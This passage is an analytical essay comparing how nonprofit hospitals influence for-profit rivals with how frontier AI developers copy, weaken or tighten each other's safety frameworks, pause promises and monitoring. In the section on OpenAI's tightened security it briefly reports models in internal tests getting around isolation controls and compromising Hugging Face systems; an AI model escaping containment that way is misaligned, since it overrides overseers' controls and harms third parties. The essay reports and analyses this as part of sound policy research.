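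Research on total spending suggests the opposite. Silverman, Skinner and Fisher (1999) found that Medicare spending grew much faster from 1989 to 1995 in areas where all the hospitals were for-profit than in areas where they were all nonprofit. Most of those areas had a single hospital, so the comparison provides little evidence about spillovers. But for-profit hospitals can save money on treating a heart attack and make up for it elsewhere, for example by moving patients into rehabilitation or home care that Medicare pays for separately.

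Kessler and McClellan's result suggests that a small minority can change how the majority behaves, which is encouraging for a mission-driven AI developer. But the minority in their study was for-profit hospitals, which influenced nonprofits by holding down costs. A nonprofit that ignores a cheaper rival may lose business, whereas a developer that takes expensive precautions doesn't put that kind of pressure on its competitors.

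### Billing

Medicare pays hospitals according to each patient's diagnosis, which gives them a reason to choose the higher-paying one when two are plausible. Pneumonia and other respiratory infections are often hard to tell apart, and in the 1990s Medicare paid about $2,000 more for the latter. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, found that between 1989 and 1996 the share of these cases given the higher-paying diagnosis rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 at those that remained for-profit, and 37 at those that converted to for-profit status.

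Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets inflated their bills almost as often as for-profits did. This resembles the nursing-home billing result and has the same weakness. After 1996, lawsuits and bad publicity sharply reduced the practice within a few years, which the example of a large nonprofit majority had not done.

Cutler and Horwitz (2000) described a possible mechanism in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-profit to For-profit Status*, which examines the sale of nonprofit hospitals in Wichita and Denver to for-profit companies. They suggested that nearby nonprofit and government hospitals copied the new for-profit hospitals, including their use of loopholes in Medicare's payment rules. Two case studies can't establish how common such copying is, but they show why it would be easy, since neighbouring hospitals can adopt a billing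 method once one hospital has shown that it works and goes unpunished.

*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan 2000) deals better with selection because it uses a rule change that affected many hospitals at once. California began paying extra to hospitals that treated large numbers of low-income patients on Medicaid. Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours responded significantly more strongly to the new money than those with few. Permanent differences in how many poor people lived nearby can't easily explain this, because the paper compares how much each hospital changed.

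Differences in the hospitals' finances did not explain the stronger response either. Duggan thought areas with for-profits were probably more competitive, and found that nonprofits' governing boards varied between markets in a way that fitted a stronger interest in profit. Duggan's published version (2002) adds that other measurable differences linked to the for-profit share did not explain the result.

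This is probably the best evidence that for-profit competitors make nonprofits respond more to money. It also shows that this can serve the public, because the programme paid hospitals to treat poor patients and the more commercially minded nonprofits did more to earn the payments. The effect of commercial pressure on a mission-driven firm depends on what customers and governments pay for. AI developers are paid very little to reduce risks to third parties, so more commercial pressure is unlikely to make them reduce those risks further.

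A more recent study by Atul Gupta, Ambar La Forgia and Adam Sacarny examined another Medicare loophole. MLO, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, reported in *How hospitals gamed a Medicare loophole to reap billions* that hospitals gained about $3 billion in excess payments. Both nonprofits and for-profits took part, though they used the money differently, and one company, Tenet Healthcare, accounted for much of the for-profit gain. Medicare was warned about the loophole as early as 1988 but left it open for another 15 years. The nonprofits' mission did not keep them from exploiting a weak rule, though it may have affected how they used the money.

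### Hospitals that change ownership

About 330 of America's 5,000 nonprofit hospitals became for-profit between 1970 and 1995. Cutler and Horwitz attributed these conversions mainly to financial worries and to how boards saw their mission. Conversions let researchers compare the same hospital under nonprofit and for-profit ownership.

The results for patients are mixed. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* found that deaths in hospital did not change after a nonprofit or government hospital became for-profit, but complications from pneumonia became more common. Sloan also described other research that found more deaths after discharge. A later study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha was more reassuring. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* concluded from it that people in Detroit may not have needed to worry when a for-profit company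 bought Michigan's largest provider of charity care.

These comparisons measure how a conversion changes the hospital itself. As with nursing homes, tracking neighbouring hospitals would be a better test of spillovers, though when a hospital is sold because it is losing money, its neighbours may have the same troubles.

### Charity care

Free treatment for people who can't pay is the hospital service most like a precaution that protects third parties, because paying customers get little from it. Several researchers have suggested that nonprofits set a standard that for-profits have to meet. A community used to generous charity care might think badly of a hospital that refused to provide any. Horwitz and Nichols noted that nobody had supported this idea with systematic evidence.

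Clement, White and Valdmanis (2002), in *Charity care*, tested it with data from California hospitals in 1996 and found the opposite. In markets with both types of hospital, for-profits provided less charity care where nonprofits provided more. The study covers one state in one year, and Norton and Staiger's point about location applies fully to it. But the result is easy to explain without assuming that for-profits are cynical. An uninsured patient treated at the nonprofit doesn't also need treatment at the for-profit, so more charity care at one hospital reduces the demand for it at the other.

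Whether this harms anyone depends on the total amount of care. If a nonprofit treats 100 more uninsured patients and its rival treats 60 fewer, 40 more people receive care, even though the rival's record looks worse. Similarly, an AI company that publishes good safety methods may lead its competitors to do less safety research. That could be harmless if the methods suit the competitors' models, but dangerous if the competitors rely on them without checking that they do. Precautions such as guarding a model against theft are different because one company's security does not protect another's model.

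### Rivals' margins

Nonprofits seem to reduce for-profit hospitals' profits. Horwitz and Nichols found that for-profits' operating margins (the share of patient revenue left after operating costs) were 1.4 percentage points higher in markets where the for-profit share was above 15%. Nonprofits' margins did not differ significantly.

Adding fixed effects for each urban area, which weakened the findings on services, made this difference slightly larger, at 1.8 points. When Horwitz and Nichols used the exact for-profit share instead of a cut-off, each additional 10 points of for-profit share was associated with a margin 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. The effect is modest but consistent, and it is the clearest sign in the hospital research that nonprofits put pressure on their rivals.

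The for-profits may have had lower margins because they cut prices, spent more on care or lost their most profitable patients to the nonprofits. Only the first two would be discipline. In AI, a competitor that takes revenue from a careless developer might likewise leave that developer less to spend on both safety and speed.

A simple model shows how a mission could lower a rival's price. Suppose each patient costs a hospital 25 to treat. A hospital that charges p, while its rival charges r, attracts

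100 − 2p + r

patients. A for-profit earns the most by charging (150 + r)/4, so two for-profits each charge 50. Now suppose that one of them is a nonprofit that values treating each patient at 15 beyond the money it receives. It acts as if a patient cost only 10, so its best price is (120 + r)/4. The nonprofit charges 42 and the for-profit cuts its price to 48. The for-profit's margin falls from 50% to about 48% of its price, and its profit falls by 15%.

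As in the earlier models of price and output, the rival improves only because the mission makes the nonprofit want more customers.

### Whether nonprofits use market power

A nonprofit that helps keep prices down while it has competitors may still raise them when it has none. American courts have considered this possibility in merger cases. In 1995 the economist William Lynk reported that California's nonprofit hospitals tended to charge less where they had more of the market. The following year, a federal court refused to block the merger of Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, partly because it accepted that nonprofits would not exploit market power as for-profits would.

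Later research contradicts that reasoning. In *Competition Among Hospitals* (2003), Gaynor and Vogt estimated how patients in California chose hospitals and how each type of hospital set prices, then simulated a merger of two hospital chains. Prices hardly changed in Los Angeles and San Diego, where patients had many alternatives, but rose by up to 58% in San Luis Obispo County, where the merger created a near monopoly. They calculated that the increase would have been almost as large if the chains had been nonprofit.

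The model above gives a similar result. When two hospitals merge, they no longer lose patients to each other by raising prices.

| Owners | Price while competing | Price after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Two for-profits | 50 | 62.5 |
| Two nonprofits | 40 | 55 |

The nonprofits charge less than the for-profits both before and after a merger, but merging raises their price by slightly more. Once merged, they charge more than two competing for-profits would, so in this example competition does more to keep prices down than the mission does. Gaynor and Vogt found that nonprofits charged lower prices but had higher markups, which would fit hospitals that set prices as if their costs were lower than they are.

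Defenders of nonprofit mergers also argue that a nonprofit with market power can use the extra money to care for the poor. Capps, Carlton and David (2020) tested this in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, using detailed data from California. They found no evidence that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to respond to greater market power by providing more charity care or unprofitable services. An AI developer could similarly argue that success at the frontier will pay for its safety work. The hospital evidence is a reason to ask for proof, such as a fixed share of revenue or computing power for safety, because even organisations that cannot pay out profits do not seem to turn extra market power into more public benefit.

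## Have rival AI companies copied safety practices?

AI companies publish their safety policies and date each version, so anyone can check who adopted a practice first and how long competitors took to follow. In a few cases, a company has named the competitor it borrowed from.

| Practice | Early adopter | Followers, with the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI (3 months), Google DeepMind (8 months), Meta (nearly 17 months) |
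| Public statement of the values a model should have | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI (about a year), Meta (promised in April 2026) |
| Formal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI (6 months) |
| Separate safeguards for trusted users | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI (6 months) |
| Criteria for which dangers a framework covers | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI (10 weeks) |
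| Filters against help with biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | Some other companies (dates unclear) |

The dates alone can't separate influence from common causes, but the reasons the companies gave help to do so.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI (2023) adopted a framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) and Meta (2025) published theirs on 17 May 2024 and 3 February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also has one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with frameworks in all.

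Anthropic regards this as a success for the race to the top. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

The companies that followed Anthropic give more of the credit to others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces its approach to a proposal "first introduced by METR", an organisation that tests frontier models. METR also says that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy followed in September. Anthropic was therefore the first company to try an idea that came at least partly from an organisation that builds no frontier models. OpenAI published its own policy three months after Anthropic, which is not long to write one, so it may already have been working on the same idea.

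A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists documents by Anthropic and OpenAI among those that informed the company's approach, along with work by METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Meta gave a different reason, writing that its framework was in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and other companies had made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta published its framework nine months later, and Google DeepMind released the second version of its own the next day, so the two companies were probably working to the same deadline.

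Anthropic's example probably had some effect on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a pledge to governments better explains Meta's decision. Anthropic could still have influenced Meta indirectly, because governments may have found it easier to ask for frameworks once three large developers had them.

### Copying in the details

Smaller features of the frameworks give clearer evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a Capability Report, on what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, on whether the protections are good enough. Six months later, OpenAI adopted both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that this parallels Anthropic's updated policy. This is strong evidence for the race to the top, since a direct competitor adopted a specific safety practice and named the company that had it first.

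The next footnote credits Meta, whose framework covered only dangers that were plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. Ten weeks later OpenAI adopted a similar list of five criteria, some in almost the same words. Meta had no reputation as a leader in safety. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, had given it a failing grade in the first edition of its AI Safety Index, according to the IEEE Spectrum article *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Companies evidently borrow useful ideas even from competitors that have no safety mission.

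Borrowing does not always make a policy stricter. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale did not fit its new criteria. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The document includes a related risk, harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's approach to that risk is still exploratory.

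One of the shared criteria improved as it passed between the companies. Meta's first framework covered a danger only if nobody could already cause it with "existing tools and resources". Read literally, the framework could stop covering a danger as soon as a rival released an AI model that made it possible. OpenAI fixed this by excluding frontier AI from the existing tools. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, has a similar qualification, so Meta may have learned from OpenAI's correction to Meta's original criterion.

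### Biological weapons, model values and hacking

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. They include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says that some companies have since added similar classifiers, but doesn't name them.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered here. A month before Anthropic turned on its classifiers, OpenAI committed to strong safeguards for any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic applies its safeguards when tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI has done the same when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The companies may have copied each other, but companies with similar models and equally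 inconclusive tests could also have reached this policy separately.

It is just as unclear whether rivals copied Anthropic in publishing the values they want their models to have. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. In April 2026 Meta promised to publish a "model spec" covering matters such as honesty and accepting shutdown, and to report how well its models follow it. Meta used OpenAI's name for the document, which suggests that it was following OpenAI more than Anthropic.

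AI companies wrote rules for limiting who can use a dangerous model before they put such limits into practice. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that sufficiently trusted users could have access under different safeguards from the public, with Anthropic controlling who got access and monitoring what they did. OpenAI included "trust-based access" in its framework six months later. Such a rule lets a developer give a model that is good at hacking to people who defend computer systems before giving it to everyone else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, argues for equipping defenders before offensive abilities become widely available.

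An accident seems to have done more than any competitor to make OpenAI slow training and tighten security. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Separately, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for the changes and does not mention Anthropic or any other rival.

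### Influence without a frontier model

Several of the most important ideas in the frameworks came from organisations that don't build frontier models. METR proposed the basic design. The research institute RAND defined a scale of security levels that Anthropic uses in its recommendations to the industry. Google DeepMind based its latest security standard on the same scale, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI also draws on risk-management standards from the international body ISO and the American agency NIST.

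Outsiders can also persuade companies to disclose more. Five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which Cumming (2025) wrote for the institute.

Governments have probably changed the substance of the frameworks more than any of these organisations has. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The document it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower. No competitor's example is known to have broadened OpenAI's definition of a serious danger nearly as much.

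Anthropic may deserve part of the credit for these laws. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could require what large companies were already doing, which is easier than inventing a new duty. But by that argument, METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would also deserve credit, and legislators can copy a practice from any respected company, including one that is not in the lead.

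METR has no products to sell, however, so it could not show that a company can follow such a policy and still compete. Anthropic could, and it reports that its stronger biological safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost, which is useful to a rival that fears losing customers. A company needs models capable enough for the safeguards to matter before it can provide this information, but they don't have to be the best. When Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, most observers considered OpenAI's GPT-4 stronger than Claude, so if Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI then, it did so while Anthropic was thought to have the weaker model.

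### How strict the copies are

The main frameworks now look alike. Each defines dangerous capabilities, requires tests for them and describes safeguards. They differ in what a company must do when the danger becomes extreme and in how a competitor's behavior affects the company's duties.

| Company and version | At the most dangerous levels | How rivals' behavior matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delays until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has a clear lead | Must match its close rivals if they are all safe |
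| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Releases a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | A rival's weakly protected model can make its own release more acceptable |
| Meta, April 2026 | Continues development only if catastrophic risk is within acceptable levels | Uses comparable models from other companies when assessing its own |

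Before OpenAI relaxes a safeguard under its clause, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause does not require an announcement or safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning behind such clauses holds for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a poorly protected model, blocking the request on a second model achieves little. The reasoning fails when each model is a separate danger, because a rival's uncontrolled AI does not make a developer's own AI any safer. Google DeepMind partly recognises this distinction. It takes rivals' models into account when it judges the risk of misuse after release, but does not list them as a factor when it judges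 the risk that its own models will act against their developers' intentions.

These clauses create a problem for the race to the top because one careless company at the frontier can trigger them, however many careful ones there are. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI and Anthropic were both at 8, and a third company released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI's clause could then let it lower its safeguards to any level above 3 that did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, even if Anthropic stayed at 8.

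In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. This commits Anthropic to take part in a race to the top even when a rival leads, but not to delay a model while it catches up.

Anthropic's firm promises to delay apply in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when every close competitor has strong safety measures. The first gives some support to the case for leading, since Anthropic's commitment to delay is strictest when it is ahead. But neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation a race to the top is meant to improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a broader commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since given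 up that commitment, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its firm promises don't cover.

Meta loosened its safety policy in one way and tightened it in others. In 2026 it replaced "stop development", its 2025 instruction for the highest level of risk, with "develop with mitigations". But the new version also covers the danger of losing control of an AI, and in it Meta promises a safety report with each major release. The highest level used to include only models that "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, and it now also includes models whose further development could contribute substantially to one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the revision as a response to the company's more advanced models, a reason that doesn't depend on a rival's influence.

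A framework can also constrain a company less in practice than its text suggests. OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model reaches the most dangerous level of hacking ability, until the company has specified suitable safeguards. When early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The halt was not complete, because some work on Astra continued under tighter controls, but OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was over the threshold. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Its response still took substantial resources, since the new monitoring uses, by OpenAI's estimate, computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

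Independent reviewers have mostly rated the documents more highly than the commitments in them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but said it did not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The review of Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also welcomed several changes, but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

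### What the ratings show

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, so readers can check whether other companies have moved closer to Anthropic. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

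OpenAI and Google DeepMind were thus at least two steps below Anthropic in 2024 (C, C−, D+) and only one step below it in 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI now leads the index's risk assessment section. One would expect these results if Anthropic had set a good example and its closest rivals were catching up, but the rivals could have improved for other reasons.

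Not all of the lower-ranked companies have followed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received an F. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. It also advised DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks. Almost three years after Anthropic published its first policy, four of the nine companies still had none. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, where regulation is comparatively strict.

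The grades for individual subjects suggest that companies have copied policies more successfully than they have reduced the largest dangers. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. For existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely capable AI, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was already among the worst performers on existential safety in the previous edition. Meta's more detailed framework helped raise its overall rank but did not improve this grade.

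These comparisons over time are rough, because the institute changed which companies it assessed and what evidence it collected. The institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its experts may grade more harshly than others would, though this affects the absolute grades more than the order of the companies. More importantly, the index measures how careful each company is but not why. OpenAI's grade could rise because the company responded to new laws or its own accidents as easily as because it followed Anthropic's example.

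The index also contains evidence that companies copied each other in loosening safety commitments. Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some had made their promises depend on competitors. All four also gradually dropped bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Common pressures, such as the demand for military AI, could also explain these changes.

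### Whether this amounts to a race to the top

The case for a race to the top is that Anthropic was the first company to try a safety framework, its two closest rivals had similar ones within eight months, and governments then turned parts of the practice into law. OpenAI has named Anthropic as a precedent for one practice, and the gap between the leading companies' safety grades has narrowed. Even if the idea came from METR, it might have remained a proposal if no serious developer had been willing to adopt it first.

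The best reply is that safety practices spread slowly and reach the wrong companies first. Meta published a framework nearly 17 months after Anthropic did, and by then it had promised governments that it would. Anthropic says that stronger models arrive before a laboratory study of the previous ones is finished, so a delay that long leaves several generations of models without the protection. The companies that copied Anthropic fastest were also those that already took safety most seriously, but a catastrophe may be more likely to come from a company that has copied very little.

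Cost explains much of this pattern, as the earlier model of precautions that protect third parties would predict. Reports cost little to produce, and Anthropic found that filters against biological weapons were affordable, so rivals had little reason to refuse them. A company could lose its market position during a long pause, and the four highest-rated companies, including Anthropic, have all weakened or abandoned their earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's example has probably made rivals somewhat safer where safety is inexpensive, but it has done much less where safety would slow them down.

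## What frontier competition has done to mission-driven developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the industry hoping to change how others developed AI, and both have since weakened their promises to pause. One explanation is *mission drift*, in which commercial aims gradually replace an organisation's stated goal. The hospital research gives some reason to suspect this, since nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals nearby were less likely to offer unprofitable services.

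### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to ordinary shares

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. In emails that later came out in court, Altman told Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Anthropic's "coming regardless" argument has the same form.

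OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, but it has never done this.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

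In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him, but investors and employees could make that power ineffective.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on certain conditions, one of which is that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance its purpose against stockholders' interests.

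Musk, who now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and the lawsuit has not undone it.

### What OpenAI's presence did to Google

Google had the technology for a chatbot well before ChatGPT. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and in May 2021 it announced a conversational model called LaMDA but did not release it to the public. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, according to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022.

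Google then declared a "code red", announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April and released the first Gemini models in December. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that in an internal presentation Google had discussed recalibrating the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

Google's response to ChatGPT is better evidence of influence than most of the evidence on safety frameworks, because Google's behaviour changed abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Google moved faster and became less cautious. It announced a competitor in only ten weeks, and later took five months to follow OpenAI in publishing a safety framework.

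ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google, so a company with no mission could have had the same effect. But Hao argues that OpenAI's unusual origins mattered because its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's skill at raising money let it spend heavily on large models before anyone could say what they would be good for. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion on those terms. If Hao is right, the mission started the race earlier by attracting money that ordinary investors would have withheld.

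Some of Anthropic's founders were closely involved in OpenAI's effort to scale up language models. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to scale up the models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, and that he proposed using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3 to increase OpenAI's lead. But when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed for resources to build similar models. Not all of them got the resources at once, but competitors had learned from OpenAI's attempt to gain a lead which kind of model to pursue.

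### How fast Anthropic now moves

Anthropic showed restraint early on, for example by holding back the first Claude. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, arguably the most capable family of models then available, some critics said it had privately assured people that it would not push the frontier. Its published statements were weaker, so a broken promise is hard to prove, but its practice has clearly changed. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share-offering documents that its core business plan is now "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

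The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. Progress on an index that combines many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

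METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose compute normally supplies 40% of progress and algorithms 60%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve x times as fast to double the total, where

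0.4 + 0.6x = 2,

so x is about 2.7. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour becomes more productive, labour has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about seven times. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. These numbers depend on a very simple model, but they suggest that Anthropic has become one of the main sources of speed in the industry it wanted to make more careful.

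Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Either concern about racing or a desire to protect trade secrets could explain the redactions.

A discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report matters more for judging drift than the redactions do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration.

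The difference between "not yet two" and "roughly two" matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also thought that the evidence did not adequately support the February risk report's conclusion. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

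In Anthropic's favour, outsiders know about the discrepancy only because the company let METR read the private report and publish its criticism. But the finding was not obviously bad for business, because investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast, even if it alarms regulators.

### The old and new promises on pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy's February 2026 version replaced that promise with narrower ones.

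| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays release | Anthropic delays if it has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals are safer than it is |
| If rivals' models are dangerous | This does not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be | This is a reason not to promise to pause alone |
| Measures that would keep risk low | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |

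The second row shows the sharpest reversal. A footnote to the 2023 policy ruled out using other companies' language models as the baseline for judging risk, because that could cause a "race to the bottom". In 2026 Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It said that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

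Anthropic gave three further reasons: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some planned safeguards. RAND, for example, had judged that protection against the most capable governments' top-priority cyber operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought openly changing the policy was more honest. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

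The argument about total risk is serious, but the race models give it only limited support. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, even though the other two kept racing. A pause would make the world less safe only if the lost safety research and influence outweighed a reduction of that kind. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either.

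The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows the practical difference. In 2024, when Anthropic first included such a threshold, its policy still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 text, Anthropic would respond to a model that crossed the threshold with ambitious security research, detailed logs of its development work, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report. The much stricter standard, a strong argument that even governments and malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

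Anthropic had made smaller revisions earlier. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each danger level before it trained models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first applied its third level of safeguards. In May, when it applied those safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not call for such protection. Each change has a reasonable defence, but a company under commercial pressure would also tend to judge a requirement unnecessary shortly before having to meet it.

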